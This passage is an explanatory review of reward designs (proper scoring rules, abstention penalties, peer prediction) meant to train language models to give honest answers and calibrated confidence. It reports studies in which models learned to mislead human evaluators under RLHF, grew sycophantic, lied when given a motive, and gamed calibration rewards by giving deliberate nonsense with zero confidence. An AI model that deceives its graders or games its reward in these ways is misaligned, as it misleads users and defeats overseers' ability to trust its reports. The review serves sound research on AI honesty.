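# Incentive-compatible rewards for honest answers from AI systems, and whether training on them produces honest models

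## Honesty, rewards and incentive compatibility

A reward is incentive-compatible if a participant can expect to maximise it by reporting honestly. Economists and statisticians designed such rewards for people who know something that the person rewarding them does not, such as auction bidders, forecasters and survey respondents. Some of these rewards work even when nobody can ever check the report. Since 2025, researchers have tried using incentive-compatible rewards to train large language models, because people now ask these models questions whose answers they cannot check themselves, and because the usual rewards favour whatever answer a grader approves of.

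### Honest answers and truthful answers

An answer is honest if it reports what the system itself takes to be most likely, and truthful if it is true, whatever the system believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. In a variation on this example, suppose the wind gauge has jammed at zero and the model has no sign of the fault. If a user asks whether it is windy during a gale and the model says no, its answer is honest but false. If a customer who sells sailing trips then asks the same question, plainly hoping for wind, and the model says yes, its answer is true but still a lie, because all its evidence points to calm.

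In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made an early distinction between honesty and truthfulness. They argued for truthfulness as the standard because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also warned that rewarding a false statement could produce a system that believes it and therefore passes every test of honesty, which they call strategic delusion. However, Friedl and colleagues point out that a system with limited information can always be honest but cannot always be truthful. Where nobody can check an answer against the world, a developer cannot reward truth directly. The developer cannot observe the system's beliefs directly either, so a reward for honesty has to work indirectly, by making honest answers earn more reward than the alternatives.

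Measuring honesty still requires a working definition of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It then tests the model with a prompt that gives it a motive to say something false about the same matter, and counts a lie if the answer contradicts that belief. The paper reports that none of the 30 models it tested from early 2025 was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases; the remaining cases were lies, evasions or ones with no stable belief. In a set of 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so the scores don't show how honest current ones are, but the pattern is still a reason not to expect models to become more honest as they become more knowledgeable.

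### How a reward changes a policy

A language model's weights determine its policy, a rule that maps each input to a probability distribution over outputs. A model asked the same question a hundred times may answer "calm" ninety times and "windy" ten times. Training with a reward changes these proportions. A program samples answers from the policy, a reward function gives each answer a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. After many rounds, the model may answer "windy" ninety times and "calm" ten times. The model need not want the reward or know about it for the reward to steer these adjustments.

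The standard version for chat models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a sample of answers, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. The chat model, or policy, then trains with those predictions as its reward, because asking a person about every sampled answer would cost too much.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets a similar effect without computing any reward while training runs. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. For each answer, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Δ is zero at the outset and positive once training has made the answer more likely. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries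 to make small, is

−log σ( β (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two Δs grows, so training shifts the odds towards the preferred answer.

The preference labels on the pairs therefore serve as the reward. They can come from a human rater or from an LLM judge, a language model asked directly to grade another model's answers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists open datasets of both kinds. The labels can also come from a numerical score, by scoring several answers and pairing the highest with the lowest. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) turns game-theoretic scores into training data this way.

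### Why ordinary grading can pay for dishonesty

Both procedures reward an answer for how it looks to the grader. This does no harm when the grader can tell right from wrong. But suppose the model considers answer A most likely, while the grader shares a common misconception and marks B as correct. The model then gets full marks for dishonestly answering B and nothing for honestly answering A, so training makes B more likely. A grader with no view of its own will tend to reward confidence and apparent evidence, and a model can learn to supply both for any answer.

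Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measure this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish correctness, which is what the developer wants, from the verdict of a human with limited time, and both from the automatic proxy used in training. The proxy imitates human verdicts and so shares human weaknesses, which means that a policy that exploits the proxy may also exploit people.

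Wen and colleagues trained one model, built on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Its reward model had learned from human verdicts on such arguments in one run and from general chat preferences in another. A second model, built on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the few easy tests that human evaluators tend to write. Then 35 freelance readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Neither group knew which outputs came from before training and which from after. Wen and colleagues published their code as MisleadLM.

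| Set-up in Wen and colleagues | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

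Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model fabricated evidence that readers found more convincing than what it had fabricated before. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the evaluators' tests but failed the full test set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more correct, and their errors misled people far less often.

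These numbers now deserve much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the question-answering runs was never given the passage. It scored only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward persuasiveness but had no basis for rewarding correctness. The policy did receive the passage, but the training program cut it from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 480. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Chandna and colleagues then reran the set-up with the general reward, gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original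 it had stayed near 50%.

The rerun covers only one of the three set-ups, involves no human evaluators and does not isolate the cause. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluation works under the same limits. Even granting that, the original experiment seems better as an illustration of the mechanism than as an estimate of how strongly ordinary RLHF produces it, because a grader that could not see the source could reward only how convincing an answer was.

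Nobody in this exchange disputes that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and other experiments support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with the top rating rose to more than 80%, but four kinds of misleading language also increased on a benchmark called Marketplace, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports more misaligned behaviour when the reward is based only on how far a listener's belief moves, because such a reward does not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. A reward that also depended on the means of persuasion helped. Replacing the human with an LLM judge does not solve the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model trained against an automated judge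 of moral arguments learned a decisive tone without gaining better judgement.

A more accurate reward model may not fix this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) assumes a reward model with unlimited data in its mathematical analysis and still finds that training amplifies sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because the preferences themselves are biased. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, but that pairwise comparisons tend to rate their arguments for the other side as higher in quality. This result is preliminary, but if it holds, a developer who builds DPO pairs from such comparisons would be training against honesty even where honesty is more persuasive.

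### Incentive compatibility and equilibrium

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that produce a desired behaviour, suggests changing what the payment depends on, rather than improving the grader. One example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder. Compared with bidding $100, bidding $120 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120. If that bid is $110, she wins and pays $10 more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding $80 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100. If that bid is $90, she loses a painting she could have bought for $10 less than it is worth to her. She therefore does best to bid exactly $100, and the auctioneer learns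 what the painting is worth to her without being able to check it.

Payments that look sensible often lack this property. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2 either way. An evaluator who is 60% sure expects $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting doubt. Claiming certainty also pays best on average for anyone who leans even slightly one way. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities.

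A payment rule is incentive compatible if no participant expects to gain by reporting dishonestly while the others report honestly. In a second-price auction, honesty is best whatever the other bidders do, but rules for answers that nobody can check usually give a weaker guarantee. They make honesty an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. There can be more than one equilibrium, as with driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France, so participants may not end up in the honest one.

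Most of these rules also deal with private information, which one participant has seen and the others have not. Each participant must then act on expectations, which start from a prior, the probabilities the participant assigns before seeing anything. Many results assume a common prior, meaning that all participants hold the same beliefs about how their private information is jointly distributed and differ only in what they have seen. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each participant's strategy is the best on average, given the prior and what that participant has seen.

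Mutual information measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If two people watch the same coin toss, an honest report from one removes all doubt about what the other saw, but if they watch separate tosses, it removes none. When they watch the same toss and one of them reports at random, their reports have no mutual information. Always naming the opposite side preserves the mutual information, because a listener who knows the habit can reverse the answers. Peer prediction pays a participant by comparing its answer with other participants' answers. It relies on the loss of mutual information that random reports cause, but it also has to handle consistent reversal, which causes no such loss.

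### From a payment to a trained model

For the bidder at the auction, a proof about the payment rule settles almost everything, because she can understand the rule and act in her own interest. Training produces a language model's policy, which leaves two separate questions. The first is whether the reward favours honesty, and under what assumptions. Mathematics can often settle this. The second is whether training on the reward produces a model that is honest elsewhere, on questions the reward never covered or could not grade. A proof about the reward cannot answer this. Suppose developers reward the weather model for correct answers about rain and temperature, which they can check. The trained model might report its best guess about everything, or it might equally give whatever answer the graders would have accepted. Both policies earn the same reward on rain and temperature, and they may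 differ only when someone asks about the sunshine, which nobody measured.

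## Rewards for stated confidence when answers can be checked

A developer can check the weather model's answers about rain against the record, but the record doesn't show how sure the model was. If it says "rain" and rain falls, it may have been nearly certain or just guessing. To find out, the developer has to ask for a probability and design the reward so that the honest probability is the best one to state. Statisticians worked out how to design such rewards for human weather forecasters decades ago.

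### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened. The rule is proper if her expected payment is highest when she states the probability she believes. Let p be the probability of rain she believes and q the one she reports. Under the rule that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, she loses the squared distance between her report and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0. She therefore receives −(1 − q)² if it rains and −q² if it stays dry, and she expects

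−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The term −p(1 − p) does not contain q, so her report cannot change it. The term −(q − p)² is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. Her expected payment is therefore highest when she reports honestly, and a misreport lowers it by the square of the distance between her report and her belief.

The logarithmic rule pays ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it stays dry, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. She expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression as q changes is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the peak is again at q = p. (The same rule can pay one model for predicting another model's answers.)

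A simpler payment would be q if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't. This rule is not proper, although it looks fair because more confidence in the right outcome earns more. The expected payment is 1 − p + (2p − 1)q, which is a straight line in q, so forecasters do best by reporting 100% if they think rain is more likely than not and 0% if they think it is less likely. The table shows the expected payment under each rule for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60%.

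| Reported chance of rain | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule | Linear rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% (honest) | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 80% | −0.28 | −0.78 | 0.56 |
| 100% | −0.40 | −∞ | 0.60 |

Wen and colleagues' payments to their programming evaluators had the same defect as the linear rule.

The guarantee of a proper scoring rule, like that of a second-price auction, holds whatever anyone else does and requires no common prior. It does require that someone observe the outcome and that the forecaster be unable to influence it. A weather forecaster meets the second condition, but a language model that rates its own answers does not, because it also chooses those answers.

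### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't require a probability with each answer. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average.

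In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one often enough cannot work it out. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. It also seems to have some of the information needed to do so, because OpenAI's measurements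 on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a rubric that may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

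The proof about grading is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the problem it explains, because the evidence comes from a survey of benchmarks rather than from training runs.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a wrong answer loses k points, while a correct one still earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has an expected value of p − (1 − p)k, which is positive only if p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make abstaining the best choice below some confidence t, the grader should therefore set

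k = t / (1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print a penalty of 2 for 75%. Under their formula, a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt them and to state the threshold in each question. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how confident it must be before answering. If the threshold were not stated, a cautious model would do best under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

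A rational test-taker would make that adjustment after reading the instructions, but a trained policy may not. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train this behavior directly, using the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed and a random threshold for each training question. Although the training gave the model the right incentive, its rates of refusal and hallucination afterwards hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt.

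A fixed reward for abstaining seems easier to learn. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination in several models. But a fixed reward or penalty teaches only one confidence threshold for answering, so developers generally have to retrain the model or choose another if errors are more or less harmful in their application. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims to overcome this limitation and give fine-grained control over the threshold.

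### Paying for the answer and the confidence together

A stated probability is more useful than a choice between answering and abstaining, because each user can apply their own threshold to it. But scoring a model on its confidence in its own answers creates a loophole. The highest possible reward under the Brier rule is 0, and a model can get it on every question by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

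Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT tested this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They first trained a model for correctness, then continued its training with the Brier reward alone. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which was perfectly calibrated because none of the answers were correct.

Their remedy, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a payment for being right. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

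R = a − (q − a)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence to state is again q = p, which earns p², so honest reports earn more when the answer is more likely to be correct. Suppose a model takes answer A to be 60% likely and answer B 30% likely. Its expected reward is 0.36 for giving A with 60% confidence, 0.20 for A with 100%, 0.09 for B with 30%, and 0 for deliberate nonsense with 0%. The reward therefore favours honesty in both the answer and the stated confidence.

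Damani and colleagues prove that other proper rules also work if the reward for correctness is large enough to outweigh anything a model could gain by choosing a worse answer. No finite reward is large enough for the logarithmic rule, because its penalties have no limit. If the reward for correctness is 1 and the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected total reward for an honest report is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model would earn more by giving deliberate nonsense with zero confidence, for a total reward of 0.

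Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game to test whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic rule soon did this almost every time and scored 0% accuracy, while the model trained with the Brier rule made real predictions and got 34.4% right. Training with the logarithmic rule on ordinary factual questions didn't cause this collapse, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit the loophole. Accuracy on those questions was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier rule.

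Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) take this further in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They look for every pair of rewards, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, under which a model gains nothing by answering badly on purpose. The Brier reward meets this condition only if its weight is no greater than that of the reward for correctness. If its weight were twice as large, deliberate nonsense would earn more on average than any honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. Unlike Damani and colleagues, they report this kind of cheating on realistic datasets too. The cheating was selective, and rewards that met the condition were resistant to it.

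They also show that the abstention penalty and the scoring rule belong to the same family. Stating a confidence of 70% is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. A developer could apply the penalty t/(1 − t) at every threshold t and take a weighted sum of the results. Tan and colleagues prove that under any such sum, a model gains nothing by misstating its confidence or answering badly on purpose. With a weight of 2(1 − t), the sum is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

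Two rewards can peak at the same stated confidence but penalize deviations from it differently. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under the RLCR reward, stating either 80% or 40% lowers its expected reward by 0.04. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value also peaks at 60%, but stating 80% lowers it by about 0.077 and stating 40% by only about 0.038. A model that always stated the best confidence would behave identically under both rewards, but in their experiments, models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalized less. A trained model rarely states exactly the confidence that maximizes its expected reward, so its errors also depend on the shape of the reward around the peak.

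Newer methods build on the RLCR reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of answers.

### What the trained models learned

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two sets of questions. The first set was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but left out one of the two necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so that the model could not answer some questions reliably. The second set was 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For each question, the model reasoned, gave its answer, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it and then stated how confident it was.

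They compared this model with one trained only for correctness. They also compared it with a setup in which a separate classifier, itself a full-sized language model, read the correctness-trained model's solution and estimated the chance that it was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy when answers are sorted into ten bands by confidence. This gap can be small even if a model's confidence is no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so they also measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

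| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: none (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
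| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: correctness, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on questions like those in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. The correctness-only model stated a confidence near 100% for nearly every answer. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of just 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

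Some of this carried over to other datasets, but the average error of 0.21 was still large, and the error varied widely between datasets. After HotpotQA training, it was 0.06 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which the model scored only 12%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, RLCR made calibration worse than correctness-only training did, with an error of 0.30 against 0.09. The RLCR model got 91% of those questions right, so it must have understated its confidence to have an error that large. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated there because it always stated high confidence and the questions happened to be easy. After mathematics training, RLCR's error on other datasets was only slightly lower than that of the better of two classifiers (0.25 against 0.27).

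A version of the mathematics model that was first trained to imitate written uncertainty analyses had the lowest calibration error, but its accuracy on other datasets fell to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the instructions raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

They also trained two other models on HotpotQA. With OLMo-2-7B, calibration error was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after correctness-only training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the benefit was smaller (0.23 against 0.36), but on other datasets RLCR again reduced the error substantially, from 0.29 to 0.17.

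Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) close the loophole differently in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their model answers first, and the training program then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. Since the model can't increase its reward by changing its answer, they can safely use the logarithmic rule, with a cap so that a wrong answer given with complete certainty does not receive an infinite penalty. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

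This result also carried over unevenly to new datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA it did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although discrimination, the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared their method with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe was slightly better calibrated on TriviaQA, with an error of 0.019, but did worse on both new datasets.

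All the models in these two papers have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The improvement on questions similar to the training questions is consistent enough across model families to seem reliable. It also seems to carry over partly to new kinds of question, but wider questions about how honesty generalises need other evidence.

### Whether a calibrated number reports a belief

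These rewards make only a model's stated confidence in checkable answers honest, and even calling that honest assumes that the model states a number to report a belief. A human forecaster who wants the highest payment has to consult her belief to decide what to say. Training doesn't require that step. It shifts the policy towards numbers that match how often the answers are right, however the model produces those numbers.

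Good calibration alone therefore proves little. A model that gets 60% of a test right and states 60% every time has a calibration error of zero, but its number doesn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Discrimination rules out this case, and the RLCR model did use the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA. But the separate classifier in the same experiment was also well calibrated and showed some discrimination. Nobody would call its number the other model's belief, because it was an outside estimate of that model's success. A model could similarly learn to estimate its own success from surface features of the question. In the HotpotQA training data, for instance, it could do this fairly well by checking whether the necessary paragraphs were there. The improved discrimination on unrelated datasets suggests that the models learned more than this, though it doesn't identify what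 they learned.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looks inside models to see where their stated confidence comes from, and considers two possibilities. The stated confidence might only reflect the probabilities with which the model generated the words of its answer, or it might come from a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026, Google DeepMind) tested four models that do not reason at length before answering. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The probabilities of the answer's words, after adjustment for calibration, were more closely tied to correctness. When Kumaran changed the internal activations of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, along a direction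 specific to stated confidence, the model's later decisions to abstain shifted accordingly. This evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects an internal state that affects behaviour. Kumaran interprets that state as readiness to commit to an answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar split, in which stated confidence is uninformative but internal signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It cites Miao and Ungar's finding that models encode stated confidence and these internal signals along unrelated directions. If so, a calibration reward may work by connecting the stated number to information already in the model, which is how Bani-Harouni and colleagues interpret their own results. Researchers could test this by repeating Kumaran's experiments on the same model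 before and after training with a proper scoring rule, and checking whether its stated confidence comes to follow correctness more closely than it follows commitment.

A model's stated confidence can be tested for consistency without access to the model's internals. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model analyse the same answer several times, and its stated confidence usually varied little. They also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one of these answers can be correct, the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets it exceeded 100%, though by less than for the correctness-only model, so the model's stated confidences in rival answers could not all have come from one coherent set of beliefs.

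## Rewards for answers that predict other answers

Proper scoring rules can't be used when nobody will ever observe the outcome. Peer prediction uses another participant's answer in place of the outcome. Economists and computer scientists developed it for product reviews, image labels and peer-graded coursework, where the right answer may cost too much to find or may not exist.

One example can show how the main methods work. Ann and Ben read the same proof by a student, and each judges whether it is valid or flawed. Half of all proofs are flawed. Each reader is right with probability 0.8, whether or not the other is right. They agree 68% of the time, because both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04.

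### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule gives Ann a reward of 1 if her report matches Ben's and 0 if it doesn't. When Ben is honest, Ann averages 0.68 by being honest too, 0.32 by reporting the opposite of her judgement, and 0.50 by calling every proof valid. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium here, and it remains one as long as between 20% and 80% of proofs are flawed. Outside that range, a reader who reaches the less common judgement should expect the other reader to disagree.

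Suppose instead that 90% of proofs are valid. When Ann finds a flaw, the chance that the proof really is flawed is only 31%, because her mistakes about valid proofs outnumber the flawed proofs she catches. The chance that Ben also calls it flawed is 38%. She earns more on average by reporting "valid", which matches Ben's report 62% of the time. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) describes this drift towards whatever answer participants expect to be popular as the critical drawback of paying for agreement. The rule also has an equilibrium in which both readers call every proof valid and earn the full payment every time without reading anything.

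*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) notes that paying more for agreement on a rare answer helps with the drift. In Kamble and colleagues' version, the payment for agreeing on an answer is divided by the square root of how often two people evaluating the same item both give that answer. When 90% of proofs are valid, two honest readers both say "valid" about 58% of proofs and both say "flawed" about 10%. If Ann has found a flaw, she expects a payment of 0.38/√0.10 ≈ 1.22 for reporting it and 0.62/√0.58 ≈ 0.81 for hiding it. The frequencies have to come from many items, although each person can evaluate as few as one. The method also assumes that everyone's answers about an item come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for "Did the handyman arrive on time?" but not for "Did you like this film?", where one person's answer may be a poor predictor of another's.

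### Scoring the forecast behind an answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named peer prediction in 2005. Their idea was that Ann's judgement is evidence about Ben's, so the designer of the payment can convert her report into a forecast of his. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, by Witkowski and Parkes, describes the steps. Ann reports her judgement, and the designer, who knows the prior, calculates how likely Ben is to give each answer if Ann's report is honest. The designer then scores this forecast against Ben's report using a proper scoring rule, and Ann receives the score.

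This removes the reason to side with the majority. When 90% of proofs are valid, a report of "flawed" becomes a forecast that Ben has a 38% chance of saying "flawed", and a report of "valid" becomes a forecast of 22%. If Ann has found a flaw, she believes the chance is 38%. Under the logarithmic rule (with logarithms to base 2), she expects a score of −0.96 for the honest report and −1.07 for the dishonest one. She still expects Ben to disagree with her, but the honest report's forecast already gives that a 62% chance.

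The method has two weaknesses. The designer must know the prior, and the forecasts assume honesty even when nobody is honest. With valid and flawed proofs equally common again, two honest readers average −0.90. If both call every proof valid, they average a higher −0.56, because they agree every time while the designer still forecasts 68% agreement. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reports mixed experimental results: participants reported honestly in some studies and colluded on uninformative answers in another.

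### Doing without the designer's prior

Prelec had published a way to avoid the first weakness a year earlier. In his Bayesian truth serum, each participant gives an answer and also forecasts what share of the others will give each answer. A prediction score rewards the forecast. An information score rewards the answer, and equals the logarithm of

(share of participants who gave this answer) / (share that another participant forecast for it)

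An answer therefore earns more if it is surprisingly common. Ann's judgement is a sample of what readers of this proof think, so she has reason to expect that others underestimate how many people share it. Suppose a large crowd reads each proof, 90% of proofs are valid, and 80% of readers report a flaw when the proof has one. Readers who missed the flaw forecast that only 22% will report a flaw, and those who found it forecast 38%. If Ann has found a flaw, she expects an information score of about 0.18 for reporting it and −0.45 for hiding it, even though she thinks most readers will probably call the proof valid.

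Prelec also proved that no other equilibrium has a higher average information score than the honest one. The proof assumes infinitely many participants who share a prior and receive the same kind of information. Later methods work with small groups, but most don't guarantee that the honest equilibrium gives at least as large a reward as any other.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the need for forecasts by using several questions. Their rule, now known as correlated agreement, adds 1 to Ann's reward if her report on a proof matches Ben's report on the same proof, and subtracts 1 if it matches his report on a different proof. Two honest readers agree on 68% of shared proofs and 50% of mismatched ones, so they earn 0.18 on average. If both call every proof valid, they always agree on shared and mismatched proofs alike, and earn nothing. The rule also rewards honesty when the honest judgement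 is unpopular. When 90% of proofs are valid and Ann has found a flaw, Ben has a 38% chance of calling the same proof flawed and a 26% chance of calling a different one flawed. She therefore expects 0.12 for reporting the flaw and −0.12 for hiding it. Shnayder and colleagues extended the rule to questions with more than two possible answers.

Correlated agreement relies on the questions being alike and on each participant treating them alike. These conditions fail on a maps platform that asks users about very different places in a city, the kind of case *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* addresses. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) gives the subtler example of a reviewer who likes a paper but knows that its topic is unpopular. If the payment depends on how reviewers' ratings relate across all topics,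 she may conclude that it will be based on the wrong relationship between her rating and the next reviewer's, and the argument for rating honestly no longer holds.

### Payment as mutual information

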